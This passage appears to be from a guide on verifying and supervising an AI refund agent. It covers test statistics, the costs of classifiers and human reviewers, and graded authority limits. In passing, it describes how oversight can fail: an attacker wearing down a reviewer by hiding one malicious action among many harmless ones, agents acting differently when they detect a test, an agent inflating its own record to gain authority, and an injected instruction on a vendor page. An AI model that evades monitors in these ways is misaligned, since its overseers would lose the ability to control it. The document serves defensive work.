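In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Predicting violations therefore does not remove the trade-off between missing violations and blocking safe actions.

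The predictions also depend on the chosen facts. If customers who write angrily are more likely to receive a promise that the agent can't keep, but no fact records their tone, the program gives them the same estimate as everyone else. The counts describe the agent that produced the earlier runs, so the shop would have to collect new counts after changing the model or its instructions, or adding the reminders.

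## Testing the choices that remain with the model

A shop that hasn't launched its agent has no earlier runs to count, so it has to generate runs in a test. Fixed rules already limit what the agent can refund. The test has to measure how often the model chooses well within those limits, for instance when a customer writes on day 34 with a good excuse.

### From a customer's message to a pass or a fail

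The tester first decides which outcomes are acceptable. Take the customer who offered to keep her cracked $80 lamp for half the price and mentioned a new address. The shop might accept either a half refund or a refusal:

```
pass only if:
    refunds on the order total $0 or $40
    the reply matches the refund record
    the new address is pending
    nothing else in the database has changed
    the agent read no other customer's order
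```

Code can check every line except the second, which needs a person or a model to read the reply. The last line uses the log of tool calls, because reading an order leaves the database unchanged. The agent's summary can't replace these checks. Reddy and colleagues found that most failures with airline bookings left wrong records without any tool reporting an error.

The test messages should come from real customers, with each kind about as common as it is in practice. Unusual cases, such as the fake manager's note, belong in a separate set with its own score. Otherwise the overall failure rate depends on how many the tester happened to include.

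Each run needs a fresh copy of the database and a payment service that records payments without making them. Without the fresh copy, refunds from one run would use up the customer's monthly limit in the next. If the agent asks a question, a second model can play the customer.

The tester also has to repeat runs. *SaaS-Bench* describes an expense-reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences, and recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts.

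### What a clean record supports

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean test, the tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't reject is:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
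```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The table shows how many runs she needs for three claims, and how many if one run fails:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

One failure in 299 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The tester should decide in advance how many runs to make and how many failures to allow. If she plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 whenever exactly one fails, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

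If developers change the agent after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar point about conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure.

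Common advice on sample sizes falls well short of these numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 20 runs for tests of safety constraints. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so such a test can catch a constraint that the agent breaks often but can't show that violations are rare.

The calculation also requires independent runs on messages sampled from those the agent receives in real use. Thirty messages repeated ten times each don't count as 300 independent runs. If the agent handles each message either always correctly or always wrongly, the repeats add no information, and 300 runs without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 10%.

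### More messages or more repeats

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs each of *M* messages *N* times, the variance of the average success rate is:

```
variance = (B + W/N) / M

B = variance of the true success rates between messages
W = average of p × (1 − p), where p is a message's success rate
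```

More repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose the agent always handles half of the messages correctly and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Then *B* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.08, and the shop could spend 1,000 runs in several ways:

| Messages | Runs of each | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 points |

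If the shop wants only the average, new messages are therefore a better use of runs than repeats. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rewritten versions of a programming task. A run on a new version samples the task as well as the agent's randomness, which is all that a repeat samples.

Repeats are still needed to find the messages that the agent handles inconsistently. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. For the shop, a few hundred messages with three to five runs each seems a reasonable compromise.

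*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends redesigning any test that passes only 40% to 60% of the time. That makes sense if the test is ambiguous. But if the agent refunds half of the customers who tell the same story and refuses the rest, the shop should keep the test and change the agent.

### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of succeeding five times in a row. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success, which here is 99.999%. It suits a programmer who can generate five versions of some code and keep one that works. The shop can't take back a bad reply once it has been sent to a customer, so pass^k is more relevant to it.

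The same arithmetic applies within a run. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and needs twenty correct actions, it completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its runs. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each action right 99.95% of the time.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and neither works for a success rate averaged over different tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested a coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have solved 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% in at least one. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were nearly impossible.

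Actions within a run also affect each other. An agent that misreads an order may recover when `issue_refund` rejects the call, or it may repeat the mistake in every later action. In one pair of runs at temperature 0 that Bjarnason and colleagues examined, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole folder and solved the task. Testers should therefore measure success over complete runs instead of multiplying estimates for single actions.

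Some failures also recur however often the agent tries. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical agents, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right on all three attempts. Retrying is unlikely to fix these failures, but a test that includes the right task will reveal them quickly.

### How far scores move by chance

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score changes when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

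A single pass therefore can't establish a gain of two or three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about this many passes, where *s* is the standard deviation between passes:

```
passes = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²
```

With the study's median *s* of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine passes and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Nine passes through 500 tasks are 4,500 runs for each agent. The result applies only to those 500 tasks, because the formula leaves out differences between tasks.

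Published comparisons often involve gaps of this size. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically. The median margin was 3.4 points, and detecting it would take between 5 and 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. Every model attempted each of 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general assistant tasks five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of tool results, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

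Part of that result depends on how Rabanser and colleagues defined reliability. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A model can therefore become far more useful but less reliable by this measure. They deliberately separated consistency from success, so the consistency score makes sense only alongside the success rate.

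The study's other findings are easier to apply. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request, so the shop should test several wordings of each complaint. The newest models tested broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which supports having code calculate amounts. However, a model judged the violations, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

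Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can have a good average even if it causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### Testing whether a change made the agent worse

After editing the instructions, the shop wants to know whether the agent has become worse. *AgentAssay* gives a verdict of pass, fail or, when there are too few runs to decide, inconclusive. By its calculation, detecting a 10-point drop in success takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That is about right if the shop already knows that the old version succeeded 90% of the time. If it has to estimate the success rates of both versions, it needs roughly 215 runs of each.

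A suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each makes 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. *AgentAssay* reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed. After each run, the program updates a ratio that compares how well two success rates, say 80% and 90%, explain the results so far:

```
ratio = 1
after a success: ratio = ratio × 0.8/0.9
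after a failure: ratio = ratio × 0.2/0.1

stop and report a drop    if ratio ≥ 18
stop and report no drop   if ratio ≤ 0.105
```

A sequential test stops after five failures in a row or twenty successes in a row, and takes longer when results are mixed. In an evaluation with five models, three scenarios and 7,605 runs, sequential testing needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed sample.

*AgentAssay* also compares summaries of what the agent did, such as which tools it used. These comparisons detected 86% of changes in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily harmful. An agent that starts reading the order twice may still make the same decisions.

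Running both versions on the same messages also saves effort, because the tester can ignore every message on which they get the same result. *The Regression Tax* (2026) used this method on 486 tasks to test whether written guidance helped agents, counting the tasks gained and lost. Small tests can still miss real differences. If the two versions are equally good, the probability that six changed results all go in the same direction is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%, while for five it is 6.25%. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six changed results. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a comparison on 60 tasks would detect a true five-point improvement only 7.9% of the time, and that a reliable comparison would take 157 tasks.

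With only one run per task, some of the gains and losses will be due to chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead uses several runs per task and compares which tasks an agent solves every time, before and after a change. The shop could do the same with five runs of each message.

A change to a gate needs fewer new runs, because the agent behaves as before until the gate first blocks something. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested two gates that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs without the gates couldn't show whether either was acceptable, because it contained no refusals. They then restored the saved state just before each refusal and ran only what followed. This led to the same decisions as a live test but needed half as many calls to the agent. To do the same, the shop would need to save the database and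 the model's context before each refund request.

### When the test itself misleads

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles real use and that the grader is right.

Test tasks are often tidier than real ones. A tester may give every customer one account and one recent order, while a real customer may have two accounts, a half-refunded order and a complaint about another order. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that test runs that each started in a clean workspace did not accurately predict live runs in a workspace that several runs shared. A shop that resets its database before every test should therefore reset it to a state as messy as its real records, including partly used refund limits.

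Graders make mistakes in both directions. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong reference answers. Measured accuracy rose significantly on the corrected set. Wrong answers of this kind can make a good agent look bad, while a grader that misses failures makes a bad agent look good. If it misses a share *m* of them, the upper bound after a clean test becomes:

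```
3 / (n × (1 − m))
```

With a grader that misses 20% of failures, 299 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%. The actual limit may be higher, because the agent and the grader can fail on the same cases. Littlewood and Strigini described how programs that separate teams write independently for the same task tend to fail on the same hard inputs. A customer's misleading story could similarly deceive both the agent and a model that grades it. A person should therefore read a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

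An agent may behave differently if something reveals that it is in a test. Zhao and colleagues list such cues among the reasons why test results may not carry over to live use. In their experiment, just telling the agent about a gate made the test results mispredict live runs in which it wasn't told. A customer called Test User or an order dated 2019 could also be a cue. Testers can remove the obvious cues, but they can't be sure that none remain. The shop should also check a random sample of live cases by hand and compare their failure rate with the failure rate in the test.

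### Why tests can't rule out rare, severe harm

Testing for very low failure rates was difficult long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years for a single copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

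Littlewood and Strigini expressed the same limit as a forecast. If a program has run for some time without failing and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only 50%. After 299 clean runs, for example, there is a 50% chance that the next 299 will also be clean. Claiming much more requires other evidence, such as a proof about the design.

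Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A refund agent fits this description better than a flight computer, since the shop can simulate years of requests in parallel. The 7,605 runs in *AgentAssay* cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, the three million failure-free runs needed to support a claimed failure rate below one in a million would cost about $90,000, but at $5 a run they would cost $15 million.

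Being able to run many tests doesn't remove the limit, however. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test environment and the grader then became more important. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all software, because what a test can support depends on the system and the available evidence. In the shop's case, three million simulated messages could still leave out a trick that a thief invents next month, and a grader that doesn't recognise a certain kind of disclosure would pass it every time.

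Whether a test is enough therefore depends on how much harm a failure can do. Suppose the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a month, and 299 clean runs on representative messages support a rate of wrong refunds below 1%. That still allows up to 20 wrong refunds a month. If each is at most $50, the loss is at most $1,000, which the shop may accept. The same evidence can support using drafts, since a wrong draft does even less harm.

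Testing can't justify letting the agent read any customer's order and reply freely. A disclosure rate of 1% would mean 20 disclosures a month, and 0.1% would still mean two. A rate of one in a million would mean about one every 42 years, but the shop has no realistic way to show that the rate is that low. Restricting `read_order` to the customer's own orders keeps other customers' details from the agent, and a programmer can check that restriction with ordinary tests.

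## Dividing the verification effort across the three tiers

A programmer restricts `read_order` once, but the shop pays an employee for every refund she reviews. If she reviewed every call the agent makes, the reviews would cost far more than the mistakes they prevent. The shop therefore needs a way to decide which calls justify which checks.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a call has a probability *p* of being wrong, a check catches a share *c* of the wrong calls, and each wrong call that gets through does *H* dollars of harm. The check then prevents *p* × *c* × *H* dollars of harm per call on average. It costs *k* dollars to run. It also stops a share *f* of the acceptable calls, at a cost of *b* dollars each. The check is worth adding when:

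```
p × c × H > k + (1 − p) × f × b

break-even H = (k + (1 − p) × f × b) / (p × c)
```

For the refund agent, a few of these numbers can come from measurements on coding agents. The rest are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a call is wrong | 1% | Assumption |
| Cost of running a classifier | 1 cent | Assumption |
| Share of errors the classifier catches | 83% | Measurement on 52 coding actions |
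| Acceptable calls the classifier blocks | 0.4% | Measurement on 10,000 coding calls |
| Cost of a false block | $2 | Assumption |
| Cost of an employee's review | $2 | Assumption: four minutes at $30 an hour |
| Share of errors an employee catches | 80% | Assumption |
| The same, if she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | Measurement on 1,053 testers |

These give three thresholds:

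```
classifier:                 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.004 × 2) / (0.01 × 0.83) = $2.16
employee, catching 80%:     2 / (0.01 × 0.80)  = $250
employee, catching 13.6%:   2 / (0.01 × 0.136) = $1,471
```

The classifier saves more than it costs on any call that could do more than about $2 of harm. The employee's thresholds don't include the cost of refusing acceptable calls. If she refused 5% of them, at a cost of $2 each, her first threshold would rise from $250 to $262.

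Uncertainty in the classifier's miss rate has little effect on the threshold. The rate comes from only 52 cases, but the threshold stays between $1.97 and $2.56 across the rate's 95% interval. The cost of a false block matters more. Anthropic says a false block makes a coding agent retry once, but a customer whose refund stalls may shop elsewhere. At $20 per false block, the classifier's threshold is $10.75. The type of request matters most. If the shop's customers were as vague as the users in Ji and colleagues' stress test, the threshold would be $216. In that test, the classifier caught 29.7% of the harmful actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

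The thresholds are also almost inversely proportional to *p*. If only one call in 1,000 is wrong, the classifier is worth its cost once a wrong call would do about $22 of harm, and the attentive employee once it would do $2,500.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to errors that spread. If the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, reviewing every action is cheapest. If it is lower, reviewing some actions can still be worthwhile, but only if errors spread, because a review then also prevents the mistakes that would have followed. For the shop, *H* for a misread order should therefore include any wrong refund or misleading reply that results from it. According to the book, nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or the rate at which errors spread for agents in real use.

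### Four ways to check a month of calls

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent now makes 50,000 low-risk, 8,000 medium-risk and 400 high-risk calls a month. Suppose also that an error costs 50 cents in the low tier, $30 in the medium tier and $2,000 in the high tier, and that 1% of the calls that pass the gates in each tier are wrong.

The shop could use no further checks, have an employee approve every call, or run the classifier on every call. It could also divide the work by tier, with no check before low-risk calls, the classifier on medium-risk calls, and both the classifier and an employee on high-risk calls. The table assumes that the employee catches 80% of errors, including 80% of those the classifier misses.

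| Design | Monthly cost of checks | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $10,650 | $10,650 |
| Employee approves everything | $116,800 | $2,130 | $118,930 |
| Classifier on everything | $1,047 | $1,810 | $2,857 |
| Tiers | $951 | $930 | $1,881 |

Having people approve every call would take about 3,900 hours a month, the work of about 24 full-time employees, and would prevent $8,520 of losses. It would be better than having no checks only if more than 13.7% of calls were wrong. People also avoid constant requests for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

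The tiered design costs less overall than running the classifier on every call, for two reasons. Skipping the classifier on low-risk calls saves $896 and adds only about $208 in losses. Having an employee review the 400 high-risk calls costs $800 and prevents $1,088 in losses that the classifier would have missed.

### When the ranking changes

The second of those gains is small enough to disappear under other assumptions. The table shows the total monthly cost, including losses, when one assumption changes at a time, except that the last row also keeps the change in the row above it:

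| Assumption | No checks | Employee on everything | Classifier on everything | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10,650 | $118,930 | $2,857 | $1,881 |
| 0.1% of calls are wrong | $1,065 | $117,013 | $1,232 | $1,044 |
| 10% of calls are wrong | $106,500 | $138,100 | $19,110 | $10,244 |
| Employee catches 13.6% of errors | $10,650 | $126,002 | $2,857 | $2,784 |
| She also catches only 5.2% of what the classifier misses | $10,650 | $126,002 | $2,857 | $2,898 |

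With one error in 1,000 calls, the tiered design is barely cheaper than no checks, because the employee's review costs $800 but prevents only $109 of losses. Dropping her review but keeping the classifier on medium- and high-risk calls would reduce the total cost to $353. With one error in ten calls, the classifier is worth using even on low-risk calls.

An inattentive employee has a similar effect. If she catches only 13.6% of errors, her reviews of high-risk calls prevent about $185 of losses but still cost $800. An attacker might also tire her deliberately. In a simulation by Turan, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer, she approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When the system sent 26%, she caught the malicious action every time, although she began to miss it once the attacker used more than about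 100 harmless actions.

The last row drops the assumption that the two checks fail independently. What matters about a second check is how many errors it catches that the first one misses. In Anthropic's study, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5.2%. If the shop's employee did no better, a $2 review after the classifier would pay only above $35,100 of harm:

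```
2 / (0.01 × 6/1053) = $35,100
```

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for other checks, using 560 actions that a gate should have blocked. Two models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if those misses were independent. A second judge would therefore have caught about half of what the first judge missed, and the rules would have caught almost 90% of it. Using a second judge from another company showed no clear advantage over using one from the same company.

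### Why cheap gates belong in every tier

A gate needs no model call and no employee, so it can pay for itself even on calls where an error does little harm. If a programmer spends a day building one, at a cost of $400, that comes to about 0.06 cents per call over a year at 58,400 calls a month. If the gate catches 20% of errors, it pays for itself when the harm per error is above about 29 cents, which includes the low-risk calls. But if it also blocks one acceptable call in 1,000, and each false block costs $2, the threshold rises to $1.28. A gate in the low tier must therefore block almost no acceptable calls, so it should use only rules that can be decided from system state, such as whether the order belongs to the customer.

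Gates also catch different errors than models do. Yang took each group of three judges from a panel of four and added either the rules or the fourth judge. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 harmful actions that the three judges had let through, and the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat sending an action to a person as a failure to stop it. If sending it to a person counts as a success, the figures are 31 and 21, so the advantage of rules depends partly on whether a capable reviewer is available.

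A gate's accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors it will catch that existing checks miss. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the groups of judges had let through. The original rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in areas they weren't written for, such as cloud permissions, and no attacker in the study tried to evade them. The shop should therefore test each new gate alongside its existing checks and count the errors that only the new gate catches.

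### What each tier needs

| Tier | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Permissions and simple gates | Logs and a random sample for review |
| Medium | Gates and a model-based check | A way to undo the effect, and running totals |
| High | Gates that fail closed, then approval of the exact call, or no delegation | A record of who approved what |

#### Low risk

If 1% of low-risk calls go wrong and each error costs 50 cents, even a perfect check is worth at most half a cent per call. The shop can instead keep these calls low-risk by letting the agent read only the customer's own orders and save drafts but not send them. If something goes wrong, the shop can use logs to find the cause.

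An employee can also read 100 randomly chosen calls a month for $200. This prevents few errors directly, but it replaces the assumed 1% with an estimate and may reveal calls that belong in a higher tier. Even with this $200, the tiered design costs less than running the classifier on every call.

#### Medium risk

Here the classifier costs $143 a month and prevents about $1,992 of the $2,400 in expected losses. Having an employee review the same calls would cost $16,000, far more than all the errors could cost. That expense is a problem for the policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which sends every irreversible action to a person, whatever its value. The agent could act alone in only 7 of the 84 combinations of action, value and source of instruction in the book's grid. The shop can accept more small refunds without review because it can absorb the loss.

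How the shop sets up the classifier matters more than the price of running it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the approving model wrongly blocked 61.8% of harmless commands, and showing it what each command did reduced that to 1.0%. At $2 per false block, that would lower the cost of false blocks from $1.24 to 2 cents per harmless call.

Being able to undo a call's effect lowers *H* for the errors that every check misses. If holding each small refund for an hour let the shop recover half of the money it would otherwise lose, the remaining medium-risk loss would fall from $408 to $204. The cost rule applies to each call separately, so the shop also needs the monthly and daily caps to limit the combined effect of many calls that each look acceptable. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated effects as one of the main gaps in current systems for authorising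 agents.

#### High risk

A gate for high-risk calls should fail closed, because one $2,000 error costs as much as 1,000 false blocks. After the gate and the classifier, an employee approves the exact call, including its amount and recipient. At four minutes each, 400 approvals a month (about 19 per working day) take about 27 hours.

The calculation depends heavily on how carefully she reads them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision in which reviewers weigh effort against benefit, and they may see little reason to read closely if the consequences of a mistake feel remote. It cites five experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were easier to see. The shop can influence both by showing the order record next to the amount at risk. A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether this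 works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt sure of their work but missed defects because they ran only generic checks.

Measuring what the employee catches is a better guide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad cases among the real requests and setting a maximum workload per reviewer for each risk tier. If she caught only half of the planted refunds, her review after the classifier would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded $2,353, instead of $1,471, so on these assumptions it would no longer be worthwhile at $2,000. The shop could then improve the approval screen, reduce her workload or stop delegating such refunds to the agent. The planted refunds must be unable to pay out money if she approves them.

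The shop shouldn't delegate some actions at all. It needs no estimate of *p* to see that removing `delete_account` is cheaper than checking it.

### Where expected loss misleads

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $10. The shop could survive the second loss, but the first would bankrupt it. For harm it couldn't survive, the shop should set a limit and keep to it regardless of savings elsewhere. The same applies to unlawful actions, since the shop can't justify an illegal disclosure by arguing that prevention would have cost more than the likely fine.

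Anthropic treats one category of action roughly this way. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a classifier can only block an action it recognises, and in Anthropic's earlier test the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. A limit that must hold every time therefore belongs in permissions or a gate.

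Expected loss also depends on whose losses the shop counts. If the agent tells a customer that her neighbour complained too, the neighbour is harmed but the shop may lose nothing. Under the cost rule, the shop would then set *H* to zero and skip the check. A wrongful refusal can even look profitable, because the shop keeps the $40 it owed the customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that studies which measure only a firm's own outcomes leave out harm to people outside the firm. The shop should put a value on these harms or, where it can't do so honestly, prohibit the action.

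Finally, *p* may be unknown or change suddenly. In the book's example, a purchasing agent placed forty bad orders because of an instruction on a vendor's catalogue page. The errors all had the same cause, so an average error rate from earlier months would have been little help in predicting that day's losses. A spending cap would have limited the losses whatever the error rate.

If the shop can't estimate *p*, it can calculate the value at which a check starts to pay and ask whether it can rule that value out. For a $2 review that catches 80% of errors on $2,000 refunds, the break-even value is:

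```
p = 2 / (0.80 × 2,000) = 0.125%
```

The shop would need about 2,400 representative runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower. Without that evidence, it has good reason to keep the review.

### Confidence thresholds that rise with severity

So far every call in a tier has had the same chance of being wrong. If the program can estimate the probability *q* that a particular call is right, it can send only the doubtful ones to the employee. Rearranging the cost rule gives the confidence it needs to act without her:

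```
q ≥ 1 − k / (c × H)

H = $30:      91.7%
H = $250:     99.0%
H = $2,000:   99.9%
```

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes the same idea as a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if the system is confident enough that the action fits the request, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. The required confidence never falls as the possible harm rises. In the paper's example, an agent has to rebook a business trip after a meeting moves. It may do so without asking only if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

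They also apply the envelope to whole sequences of actions, because a company might let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

The main practical difficulty is obtaining trustworthy probabilities. A model's reported confidence of 99.9% is useful only if such judgments are wrong about once in 1,000 times, and checking that takes thousands of cases. Turan penalized policies 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to a human reviewer. The probability estimates were so weak that, on 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer. For high-risk refunds, the shop should therefore require approval whatever the model's confidence,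 and use confidence thresholds only in the medium tier, where it can collect enough cases to test them.

### Widening authority on a track record

Suppose the agent has handled refunds of up to $50 well for six months, and the shop is considering raising the limit to $100. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. This is a design rule rather than a finding, but it makes sense here because the same error rate loses more money when refunds are larger.

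Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that a good record should widen an agent's authority only beneath a fixed ceiling:

```
active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling
```

The shop might set the ceiling at $200 and start the agent with an active limit of $50. It could lower the active limit at any time and raise it when the evidence supports that, but nothing the agent does could move the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects then stay within the ceiling, provided that every action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that never underestimates an action's effects.

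An agent may be able to produce the evidence that earns it more authority. If the refund agent can mark its own cases as resolved, a high resolution rate doesn't guarantee security. The shop should then choose a ceiling low enough that it could accept the losses if the agent reached it immediately. Evidence the agent can't control, such as an employee's audit of random cases, can support a tighter limit.

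Human corrections can distort the record as well. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". If the agent is right in a share *s* of cases and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors, customers see a success rate of:

```
s + (1 − s) × c
```

An agent that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 99% of the time if an employee reviews everything and corrects 80% of its mistakes. If the shop stops the reviews because of the 99% figure, the rate of errors reaching customers rises from 1% to 5%. The shop should therefore base the agent's authority on what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it.

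Azevedo also derives the smallest share of cases that someone must review to reach a target success rate *t*:

```
share to review ≥ (t − s) / ((1 − s) × c)
```

To reach a target of 99%, the shop has to review every case if the agent is right 95% of the time, but only 62.5% of cases if it is right 98% of the time. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, they can't reach the target at either accuracy. The formula assumes that reviewers pick cases without knowing which are likely to be wrong, so targeting the likely errors well can reduce the share they need to review.

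A record of small refunds is weaker evidence about larger ones, which may attract more fraud. The shop could raise the limit to $100, have an employee review a sample of the refunds between $50 and $100, and raise it further only if the reviewed refunds turn out to be sound.

The shop also needs a rule for reducing the agent's authority. The policy in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) uses one threshold for lowering an agent's level and another for raising it, so the agent's authority depends on its history as well as its current condition. The shop might lower the limit when the success rate falls below 97% and restore it only when the rate rises above 99%, so that small fluctuations don't keep changing the limit.

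A reduction in an agent's authority must also apply to calls that are already waiting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each version of an agent's authority a number. In the paper's example, a program authorises a share order under version 41, but the agent's trading limit falls before the order goes out. The order still carries number 41 while the current version is 42, so the last check rejects it. Shajari tested this only in trading, with a simulated broker.

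People seem to adjust their own supervision in a similar way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Their trust apparently led them to supervise the agent differently, not simply less.

### Choosing what to review when time runs short

If more calls qualify for review than the employee can handle, she should start with those where her time prevents the most harm. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank cases by a score that uses the same quantities as the cost rule:

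```
review value = chance of error × chance of fixing it × harm / cost of review
```

By this score, a $300 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong can rank above a $2,000 refund with a 1% chance. If checking the first costs $1 of the employee's time and would catch an error 90% of the time, and checking the second costs $2 and would catch one 80% of the time, their scores are 27 and 8.

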